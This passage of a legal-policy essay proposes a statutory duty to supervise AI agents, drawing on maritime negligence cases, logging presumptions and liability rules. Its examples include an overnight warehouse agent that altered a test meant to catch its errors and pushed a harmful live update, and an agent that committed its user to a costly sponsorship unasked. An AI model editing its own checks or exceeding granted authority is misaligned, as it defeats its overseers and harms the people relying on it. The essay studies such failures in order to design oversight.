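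In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant has to show that a check would more likely than not have saved the food. What happens then depends on the log:

| What the log shows | Chance that a check would have prevented the damage | Result under the ordinary rule |
|---|---|---|
| The fault began two hours before a check was due | 80% | The claimant wins |
| The fault began seven hours before a check was due | 0% | The claimant loses |
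| There is no log | 30% | The claimant loses |

A company that has skipped its checks is therefore never worse off for having no log, and will sometimes win because it has none. The Pennsylvania rule reverses the incentive, because the company could almost never prove without a log that a check would have been useless, while having one would at least let it escape liability in the seven-hour case.

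Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues for a narrower approach, in which a court could respond to missing or selective logs by assuming that the full record would have counted against whoever controlled the logging, or by shifting the burden of proof to that party. IMDA's group also raised presumptions and record-keeping requirements, but only as ideas for further study. Some of its members thought courts could manage the problem as they manage other technical disputes, while others thought AI was unique.

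The case against a full Pennsylvania rule is that it punishes small breaches severely. A supervisor who checked ten minutes late would leave her employer with the same burden as one who never checked. The employer might be unable to meet that burden, because rerunning the agent on the same task may not reproduce what it did that night.

It would be better to shift the burden of proving causation to the deployer when it cannot produce a log, rather than whenever it breaches the duty to watch. The deployer should then have to prove that a proper watch would probably not have helped. If it hands over a complete log, the claimant could still have to prove causation in the ordinary way. This standard is fairer than making the deployer prove that a proper watch could not have helped, and it is enough to remove the incentive to lose the log.

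### Dividing the loss by degree of fault

For a long time, when two ships collided and both were at fault, their owners split the damage equally, even if one ship was more to blame. Historians trace the practice to the Laws of Oleron, a medieval sea code. Its compilers explained that an owner might otherwise deliberately put "an old decayed vessel" in the way of a better one, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Crowley Marine Services Inc. v. Maritrans Inc* (2008).

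The United States kept equal division until the case of the Mary A. Whalen, a tanker that ran aground outside New York Harbor on a December night in 1968. The Coast Guard had let a breakwater light go out. The captain had noticed this, but he later turned east without checking his position. He had a lookout, a chart, a searchlight, a radio-telephone and radar, but the trial judge found that he had used "nothing except his own guesswork judgment". The judge put 75 per cent of the fault on the ship and 25 per cent on the Coast Guard, but the old rule still made each pay half.

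In *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc.* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court replaced equal division with division by degree of fault. Courts now divide the loss equally only if the parties are equally at fault or the court cannot fairly measure their fault. The Supreme Court expected the change to encourage care, because it puts the strongest deterrent on the conduct most likely to do harm. The change also makes the Pennsylvania rule milder, since a ship that fails to disprove causation no longer automatically pays half.

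Article 4 of the 1910 convention already divided losses this way, but each ship owes the owner of damaged property only its own share. Suppose a similar rule applied to AI agents, and a court put 60 per cent of a €500,000 loss on the deployer and 40 per cent on a developer that had gone bankrupt. The food's owner would recover €300,000 and lose the rest. If the accident had injured someone, the convention's rule would let the victim claim the whole amount from the deployer, which could then try to recover the developer's share. Cargo owners opposed the convention in the United States because of its property rule, and their opposition was one reason the Senate never ratified it.

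### A radio that hardly anyone carried

A deployer may say that it watched its agent as closely as other companies watch theirs. Shipowners have tried a similar defence. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and two barges sank. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before, but neither tug received it. Both masters had their own radios on board, which were "partly a toy", and neither worked. The tugs' owner had not supplied the radios and did not check them.

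In the Second Circuit's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held the tugs liable even though only one towing company on that coast regularly equipped its tugs with radios. He accepted that reasonable care is usually what most people in a trade do, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Some precautions are so important, he wrote, that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

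He also had unusually good evidence that a radio would have mattered. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, at least partly because of a milder forecast that morning. One of the two masters admitted that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening report.

A company that leaves an agent overnight with full access to live systems could expect the same answer if it argued that everybody does this. Hand stressed that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, so the decision doesn't oblige the company to buy every new monitoring product. A delay on deletions, like the one Railway added after the PocketOS incident, is probably close to being that cheap and reliable. An alert script that an engineer wrote for herself, and that her employer never tested, is more like the masters' broken radios.

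### What an employer knew about its captain

When a supervisor makes a mistake, the deployer that employs her is often partly at fault, for example because it put the wrong person on watch. In most legal systems, an employer pays for damage that its staff carelessly cause at work, so the deployer will usually pay whichever of them made the mistake.

On the evening of 19 January 2002, the tug Sea King was waiting to escort an oil tanker, the Allegiance, through Puget Sound. The tanker was to overtake two tugs and pass between them. All three vessels were on autopilot with the same heading, but their autopilots did not correct for wind or current. The crews of the other two vessels made many small adjustments, while the Sea King's captain made none. As his tug drifted closer, the tanker's captain radioed to ask if he was OK. He said he was, but the tug and the tanker collided shortly afterwards.

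The Sea King had nobody looking astern, where the tanker was. Her captain also had serious alcohol and health problems, which seemed connected to his losing track of the situation. The courts held that his employer, Crowley, knew or should have known about these problems and should have looked into them before giving him command.

The trial judge put 75 per cent of the blame on the tug's side. After an appeal court held that he had wrongly excused the tanker from two collision rules, he reduced the tug's share to 70 per cent. Crowley appealed again, arguing that an overtaking ship that breaks the rule to keep clear should always bear most of the blame. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument because a court has to weigh all the facts, not just count broken rules.

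An AI deployer will often know more than Crowley did. If it tests its supervisors with planted faults, it has a written record of who misses them. A deployer might choose not to test to avoid creating such a record, but a court could still ask what it should have known. Messaging a supervisor to ask whether she is all right would also prove little, since the Sea King's captain said yes.

### Supervisor, deployer or developer

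The company that made the agent may share the blame. Yao proposes using the log to decide this, based on how the harmful step relates to what the user wanted.

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Because the agent chose how to pursue the goal he set, Yao compares him to the client of an independent contractor, who is generally not liable for how the contractor does the job. Yao would instead place liability on the developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If an agent abandons the user's goal for one of its own, Yao would hold the developer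 strictly liable for a defective product.

The warehouse agent kept to its goal but chose bad means, using access the company had given it. Under Yao's approach, the company would probably bear most of the loss as deployer. The developer's share would be larger if its product had no way to require approval before a live update, and smaller if the company had switched such a feature off.

One problem with the contractor comparison is that vaguer instructions give the user less control over the means, and so make the user look less responsible. Yao partly deals with this by assigning a larger share of the blame to users who knowingly give an agent broad authority. A court would still need to avoid treating a vague instruction such as "just get it done" as a defence.

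### Prosecuting the person on watch

Civil courts can divide a loss among several companies, but prosecutors often look for an individual to charge. In March 2025, the container ship Solong hit an anchored tanker, the Stena Immaculate, off the east coast of England, and a member of the Solong's crew died. Prosecutors charged the Solong's master, Vladimir Motin, who had been alone on watch, with gross negligence manslaughter. A jury convicted him in February 2026, and he went to prison.

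More than one person can be guilty of the same failure to keep watch. In July 2026 the cargo ship Misje Verde ran down a small motorboat carrying a family of four near Gothenburg, killing two people and seriously injuring two. *Pilot and master both convicted*, a summary of the judgment, reports that the court convicted the ship's pilot and its master and gave both men conditional sentences. A pilot normally advises the master, but this one had taken over the steering and navigation, and the court held that he had therefore taken on the lookout too. By the same reasoning, an outside consultant who starts giving instructions to a company's AI agent might take on the duty to watch it without relieving the company's supervisor of that duty.

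After an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars some months before the crash.

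The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The machine has most of the control, but the public and the courts still expect a person to be in charge, so they blame the operator. The designers then have less reason to fix the design.

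Defenders of personal duties reply that people pay more attention when they will have to answer for what happens. The laboratory evidence only partly supports this. Urging did not keep Mackworth's volunteers alert, and the threat of prosecution is unlikely to work better on a supervisor whose mind has drifted. But the threat could well deter deliberate lapses, such as streaming a television show, switching off an alarm or leaving her post. A personal duty can also help a supervisor refuse an impossible job, because "I could be prosecuted for this" is harder for a manager to dismiss than "I'm tired".

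Victims may want more than money. Bornemann (2026) reports in *Kaptenen och lotsen döms för olyckan* that the family in the Swedish case welcomed having a court examine the accident, although their lawyer said there was no joy in such a judgment.

Elish's argument is therefore strong against punishing lapses of attention that the job makes likely, and weaker against punishing deliberate neglect. Defenders of severe penalties also tend to overlook that a supervisor who fears prison has a reason to hide a near miss or alter the log that everyone else needs.

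### Paying without fault

Strict liability would avoid much of this argument, because fault no longer matters. The earlier figures for an agent with an expected loss of €500 a day show how the two systems differ:

| Checks | Daily cost of checking | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 8 hours | €90 | €350 | €440 |
| Every 4 hours | €180 | €200 | €380 |
| Every 3 hours | €240 | €100 | €340 |
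| Every 2 hours | €360 | €60 or more | €420 or more |

If courts apply the Hand formula well, a deployer under a fault system will check every three hours. It spends €240 a day, and the victims bear the remaining €100 because nobody was negligent. Under strict liability, the deployer pays both amounts. It will still check every three hours, because that gives the lowest total, but no court has to work out the right interval.

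Strict liability also affects whether the deployer uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent saves the company €300 a day. Under a fault system, the agent is worth running because the company pays only €240 for checks, but under strict liability it isn't, because the company pays the full cost of €340. Not running the agent is better for society as a whole, since its full cost exceeds what it saves.

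Members of IMDA's group worried that strict liability would treat careful and careless developers alike. That is true after any one accident, but careful developers should have fewer accidents and so pay less often. The group's concern about open-ended liability is harder to answer, because an agent's mistake can affect thousands of people, and liability does little to deter a small deployer that could not pay for such a loss. The group considered capping liability, limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, or having one company compensate the victim first and then recover money from the others.

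In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks existing law needs only targeted changes. For example, he suggests classing inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law generally holds manufacturers liable for such defects however careful they were, so this would amount to strict liability for one kind of flaw.

The EU has gone further for products with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers AI systems that companies put on the EU market or into service after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer of a defective system, which for an agent usually means its developer, has to compensate people for death, injury and some damage to property, even if nobody proves it was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, they presume that the product was defective, which is close to a presumption against whoever withholds the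 log.

However, the directive would not help the owner of the thawed food, because only individuals can claim and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It also does little about poor supervision, since a deployer is not normally the manufacturer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault that would have let courts presume causation against a deployer that failed to monitor a high-risk system as instructed. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a claimant who blames poor supervision rather than the product still has to rely on national law.

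## A draft of the duty, clause by clause

A legislature could give the owner of the thawed food something firmer than the general law of negligence by writing a rule on the pattern of Rule 5. It would need one open sentence stating the aim, followed by the details that judges spent a century working out for ships. The opening sentence could read:

> Anyone who puts a semi-autonomous AI agent to work must keep a proper watch on it for as long as it can act, using all available means appropriate to its task, so as to notice a fault and stop it before it does lasting harm.

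Nine clauses would then divide the work between the deployer and the supervisor:

| Clause | Who owes it | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The deployer must name a supervisor for every agent, and only one at a time. | Deployer | One master at a time, in IMO's code (8.7.3, 14.2.1.14) |
| 2. The supervisor must be able to recognise a dangerous step, have authority to stop it, and do no other work that interferes with the watch. | Deployer; supervisor as to other work | *The Ottawa*; Article 26 of the EU AI Act |
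| 3. The supervisor must use all available means, including automated monitors, and treat doubt about what the agent is doing as danger. | Supervisor | Rules 5 and 7 of the COLREGs |
| 4. The deployer must set checks close enough together for the supervisor to find a fault, understand it and act before lasting harm. If no check could come soon enough, the agent must wait for approval, or the deployer must limit or delay its actions. | Deployer sets the checks; supervisor makes them | "Ample time" in IMO's code (8.7.4); NRC's time margins |
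| 5. The deployer must provide an override that works at once and that the agent cannot change. The supervisor must use it when in doubt and confirm that it worked. | Both | IMO's code (16.5); Rule 8 |
| 6. Before the agent starts, the deployer must choose a fallback state for it to enter if the supervisor does not respond in time. | Deployer | IMO's code (8.4, 17.2.9) |
| 7. A supervisor remains responsible until another has understood the agent's situation and expressly taken over. | Supervisor; deployer allows the time | The STCW Code; IMO's code (14.2.1.15) |
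| 8. The deployer must keep, for at least six months, a record of the agent's actions and of the watch that neither the agent nor the supervisor can alter. | Deployer | IMO's code (9.10); Article 26 |
| 9. The deployer must not give a supervisor more agents than tests show she can watch, counting any that those agents start. | Deployer | IMO's code (5.9.4); the experiment by Veitch and colleagues |

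Two sentences would close the rule:

> A supervisor who follows these clauses must still take any other precaution that the circumstances require. A supervisor is not at fault for failing to keep a watch that no competent person could have kept.

### A named person with the power to stop

Clause 1 requires a company to make one person responsible for an agent, because if "the platform team" is responsible, each engineer can believe that another is watching. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations also specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order it to redo its work, or contest its output before anyone relies on it. One person may hold all these powers in a small company, but in a large one the supervisor may be able to pause the agent and still need the security team to cut off its access, so she has to know whether she can reach that team at night.

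Competence under clause 2 depends on the task. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people who get an agent to write software from a plain-language description may not be able to judge the code. Htin would also require training in how a system fails, and compares this with US railway rules under which staff learn the limits of automated train control. The warehouse company could have its engineers practise on old logs in which an agent altered a test.

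The closing sentence, on watches that no one could keep, protects supervisors from their employers. Without it, a company could give one engineer 40 agents and blame her for missing a problem with one of them. Htin argues that a regulator who demands a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect ordering them to breach their duty. Under the IMO's code, companies similarly should not give remote operators any task they cannot carry out safely from the centre.

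The word "competent" lets supervisors blame a dull job only for lapses that the job makes likely. Critics could object that every inattentive supervisor will use this excuse, but deliberate neglect would still be a breach.

### Whether software may keep the watch

Clause 3 allows automated monitors to do most of the watching, but a person remains responsible for it. A rival clause would go further: "A deployer may use an automated monitor in place of a supervisor if tests show that it detects faults at least as reliably."

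Supporters of this wording can cite IMO's code, which provides for either a person or an independent supervising function to continuously supervise the system that checks a ship's stability. They can also cite IMDA, which accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale.

But monitoring a ship's stability is easier than monitoring most AI agents. The stability system compares quantities such as the ship's draught and motion with known limits, whereas monitoring an agent often requires judging what a user meant. Anthropic's auto mode let overreaching actions through mainly because it misjudged what the user had agreed to. Somebody also has to decide what to do after an alarm. The rival wording would suit narrow tasks with measurable faults, such as adjusting fans to keep a room between two temperatures, but the duty should still require a person for open-ended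 work.

A more basic objection is that agents will soon be better at their work than their supervisors, and in some fields already are. If so, a supervisor who overrules an agent will usually be wrong. Courts may face this first in medicine, where a patient could complain that a doctor overruled a correct AI diagnosis. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that an AI system's better statistical performance does not by itself determine what negligence law requires. The standard of care also depends on the gravity of the harm, the cost of precautions and the usefulness of what the defendant was doing.

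Much depends on what the supervisor does when she disagrees. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, ten of them wrong, and each wrong decision costs €10,000. The supervisor objects to 20 decisions, of which five are wrong and 15 are right:

- If she replaces the agent's decisions with her own, she saves at most €50,000 by correcting five errors. If her own choice is wrong in the other 15 cases, she causes €150,000 of new losses.
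- If she can only pause the agent for a second look, at €100 a time, she spends €2,000. She still saves €50,000 if the second look gets all 20 right.

A supervisor who is worse than the agent at the task can therefore still be useful, if her power is mainly to stop the agent and ask questions. Clause 5 gives her that power and does not require her to do the agent's job. The warehouse engineer would not need to code better than the agent to notice that a freezer's temperature reading had not changed for an hour.

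Passi and Singh warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and its failures are harder to notice. That is a reason to rely more on monitors and planted faults. On some tasks, nobody may be able to tell a good step from a bad one, even with a monitor's help. The deployer would then have to rely on the hard limits and delays in clause 4, or not use the agent.

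### Fixed intervals and the risk of box-ticking

Under clause 4, the deployer calculates the interval between checks from the time to harm. The obvious alternative is a fixed interval, such as "The supervisor must check each agent at least once every four hours."

A small business could follow that rule without a lawyer, and an inspector could check compliance from the log in minutes. The rule would also give judges a clear standard from the start. But four hours would have been far too long in the warehouse case, and a fixed number would give a deployer a defence even when it knew its agent could do lasting harm within an hour.

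A regulator could combine the two by publishing default intervals for common tasks. A court would presume that a deployer who kept to the default had complied, unless it had reason to know its agent could do harm faster. Htin suggests a similar "safe harbor", in which following a widely recognised standard would count as initial evidence of reasonable care. He cites a Texas law that already protects developers who follow a risk-management framework published by NIST, the US standards institute.

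Any written duty also invites companies to treat compliance as box-ticking, and defaults could make this worse. Article 26 of the AI Act already requires more than naming someone on a form, but *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

The model rule guards against this in two ways. Its closing sentence on other precautions, adapted from Rule 2 of the COLREGs, means that a deployer can meet every listed requirement and still be at fault. The limit on numbers in clause 9 depends on tests, so the deployer has to find out what its supervisors actually notice.

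IMDA suggests tracking how often supervisors override an agent and how long they take to respond, because few overrides or very quick responses may indicate rubber-stamping. These figures are easy to collect, but a low override rate does not prove carelessness, and a supervisor who knows her employer is counting overrides can reject a few harmless requests to raise the rate. It is harder for supervisors to catch deliberately planted faults without paying attention.

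Filling in a checklist mechanically is also better than having no checklist. A form with a space for the name of whoever would be on duty at 2 a.m. would have exposed the warehouse company's main failure before the engineer went home.

### Stopping the agent, waiting and handing over

Clause 5 requires an override that the agent cannot change. IMDA similarly recommends blocking the agent's access to risky tools rather than instructing it not to use them.

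The supervisor's part of the clause is based on Rule 8 of the COLREGs. Under that rule, a crew that turns to avoid another ship must keep checking that the turn is working until the other ship is past and clear. A supervisor who stops an agent must likewise check that its queued updates and any agents it started have also stopped.

The override can be a danger if an attacker gains control of it. IMO's code calls for a separate way to cut off a remote operations centre whose security has failed, after which the ship enters a fallback state or another control station takes over. A company whose supervisor's account is stolen likewise needs a way to lock out the account and someone else who can take charge of the agent.

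For the fallback state in clause 6, IMDA recommends that software refuse an action by default when supervisors are unreachable. A legislature could write that default into the clause, and it would be right for most office work. But refusal is not always safe, so the clause lets the deployer choose the fallback. A deployer that chooses anything other than refusal should have to record why.

Clause 7 applies the STCW rule for officers of the watch. An engineer cannot end her responsibility by closing her laptop or sending a message that nobody answers. The deployer must give the next supervisor enough time to learn what the agent has done and what it is about to do.

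### Records and the number of agents

The record in clause 8 covers the supervisor as well as the agent, because a court needs to know when she looked, which alerts she received and what she did about them. The record must be kept for six months, as in the AI Act, rather than the 30 days in IMO's code, because faults like the break-ins at Anthropic can go unnoticed for more than a month.

Some of the evidence may be on the developer's computers. Passi and Singh advise deployers to insist on access to relevant logs and a right to independent review before they adopt an agent, so that they do not depend on the vendor's goodwill after something goes wrong. A large customer can negotiate this, but a small one will usually have to accept the standard terms. If courts shift the burden of proof to deployers that cannot produce a log, the small customer would be penalized for lacking a record it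 never controlled. The law should therefore require developers to hand over such records.

Clause 9 could instead set a maximum, such as five agents per supervisor. This would be simple to enforce and would stop the worst practices. But no experiment yet supports a particular number, and five agents that draft letters need less attention than one that moves money.

The tests used to set the limit should include several agents failing together. Agents built on the same model tend to share faults, so a supervisor who copes easily with one alert at a time may face 20 at once after a bad update. Under IMO's code for ships, an abnormal condition that affects more than one ship should raise an alarm, and an operator who handles alerts for several ships should be able to pass some of them to a colleague.

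### Small firms and private users

The model rule applies to "whoever" puts an agent to work, including someone who uses one at home. A rival wording would add, "This rule does not apply to personal, non-professional use." The EU has taken that approach. The definition of "deployer" on the European Commission's *Article 3* page excludes people who use an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity.

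The argument for exempting private users is that they know little about the product and have nobody to take turns with in watching the agent. In the Singapore example, Alice could not have tested whether her agent would obey her instruction to ask first. The argument against the exemption is that the victim loses just as much whoever started the agent, and a hobbyist can now rent the same agent as a bank can.

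The COLREGs make no exception for private boats. They apply to "every description of watercraft", as reprinted in NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026). Under the US rules for inland waters, though, only self-propelled vessels of 12 metres or more have to carry a copy of the rules.

The same compromise could work for agents. Private users would have to watch their agents but would be excused from the paperwork. They would meet the duty by leaving the developer's safeguards on, answering the agent's questions and stopping it when something looked wrong. Alice would probably have complied. Someone who turned off the approvals and gave an agent the passwords to other people's systems would owe the full duty of a deployer.

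Small firms have a stronger complaint about cost. Suppose alerts, logs and tests cost €6,000 a year. A company with 100 agents pays €60 for each, while a business with one agent pays the full €6,000. A two-person firm also cannot staff a night watch.

The duty depends on what the agent can do, so a small firm can lighten it by giving the agent less power. A bakery could let an agent draft messages to suppliers overnight and have it send them only after the owner has read them at seven. The reading would take her a few minutes a day. If she wants the agent to place orders while she sleeps, she can cap what it may spend.

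The fixed costs are harder to avoid, and developers can best lower them by building the safeguards in. IMDA gives the example of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. It reads files freely but by default asks before it edits them, runs commands or uses the network. It explains complicated commands in plain language, and it can ask again about a kind of command the user has already allowed if a new one looks suspicious. A small firm gets these safeguards without having to design them, although its staff still have to read the requests.

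### What developers should owe

Htin and Passi and Singh would all place duties on developers, which the nine clauses do not. Htin proposes three duties:

- **Deployers** must design the supervisor's job around what people can do. For example, a judge who uses a sentencing tool might have to enter her own reasoning before she sees its risk score.
- **Developers** must show that their systems are robust. If a system causes harm that nobody can explain, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management process.
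- **Both** must keep monitoring the system after release. Developers would have to fix weaknesses as they come to light, and deployers would report major failures and near misses to a central database.

Passi and Singh write for designers and managers rather than judges. They want developers to let users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps that produced it, and to explain what each control does. Developers should also fit the information to the user, giving detailed logs to an expert on a high-stakes task and alerts and short summaries to a beginner. Deployers should provide time, training and staff for oversight, and organise it for teams and the whole organisation as well as for individual users.

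The two sets of proposals mostly fit together, because Htin is more specific about what should happen in court and Passi and Singh are more specific about what a supervisor needs on her screen. They differ more over what counts as proof. Htin would let a developer rebut the presumption with documents showing that it had followed each step of a standard. Passi and Singh mainly object to oversight that exists formally but does not work, and such documents could easily describe oversight of that kind. A developer should therefore also have to show that, in tests, ordinary users noticed faults and stopped the agent.

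A legislature could add a tenth clause: "The developer must supply the controls, alerts and records that a deployer needs to comply with this rule." It should also include Htin's reporting duty, because clause 4 depends on knowing how quickly faults cause harm, and few deployers will have enough accidents of their own to learn from.

### The overnight agent under the rule

Suppose first that the warehouse company follows the rule. It has named the engineer as supervisor until 8 a.m. If the agent changes a test, the release system holds all updates and alerts her, and the agent cannot alter that hold. Before going home, she tries the alert and the override.

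At 1.40 a.m. the alert wakes her and shows the altered line. She cannot tell why the agent changed it, so she leaves the update on hold, pauses the agent, confirms that it has stopped and goes back to sleep. In the morning a colleague finds the faulty code. The food stays frozen, and the customers get their faster readings a day late.

She has complied, although she slept through most of the watch and never understood the fault. She was on call, like a ship's duty engineer, and once a test had changed, any update to a warehouse was held until she released it. She treated her doubt as danger, as clause 3 required. If she had slept through the alert, she might have been in breach, but the hold would still have protected the food.

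In the original case, the engineer did not comply, because she gave the agent access to live systems, arranged no alert and went home without anyone taking over from her. Under clause 7 she remained responsible all night, and under clause 3 she should have used the means she had, such as an alert or a requirement that the agent ask first. Nobody could fairly blame her for not reading a log for 14 hours, but a competent engineer could have withheld permission to update live sites before leaving.

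Her employer's breach was worse because it set no interval between checks, chose no fallback state, and let the agent edit the tests meant to catch the agent's mistakes. A court dividing the loss would probably put most of it on the company.

A third version of the night is harder to judge. The company has installed the hold and the alert, but at 1.41 the engineer presses "approve" without opening the altered test, and the update goes out. The record shows that she responded within a minute, which is an excellent response time, but never looked at the change, so she breached clause 3. If the same alert had woken her needlessly nine times that week, the company would share the blame for giving her a watch that few people could have kept.
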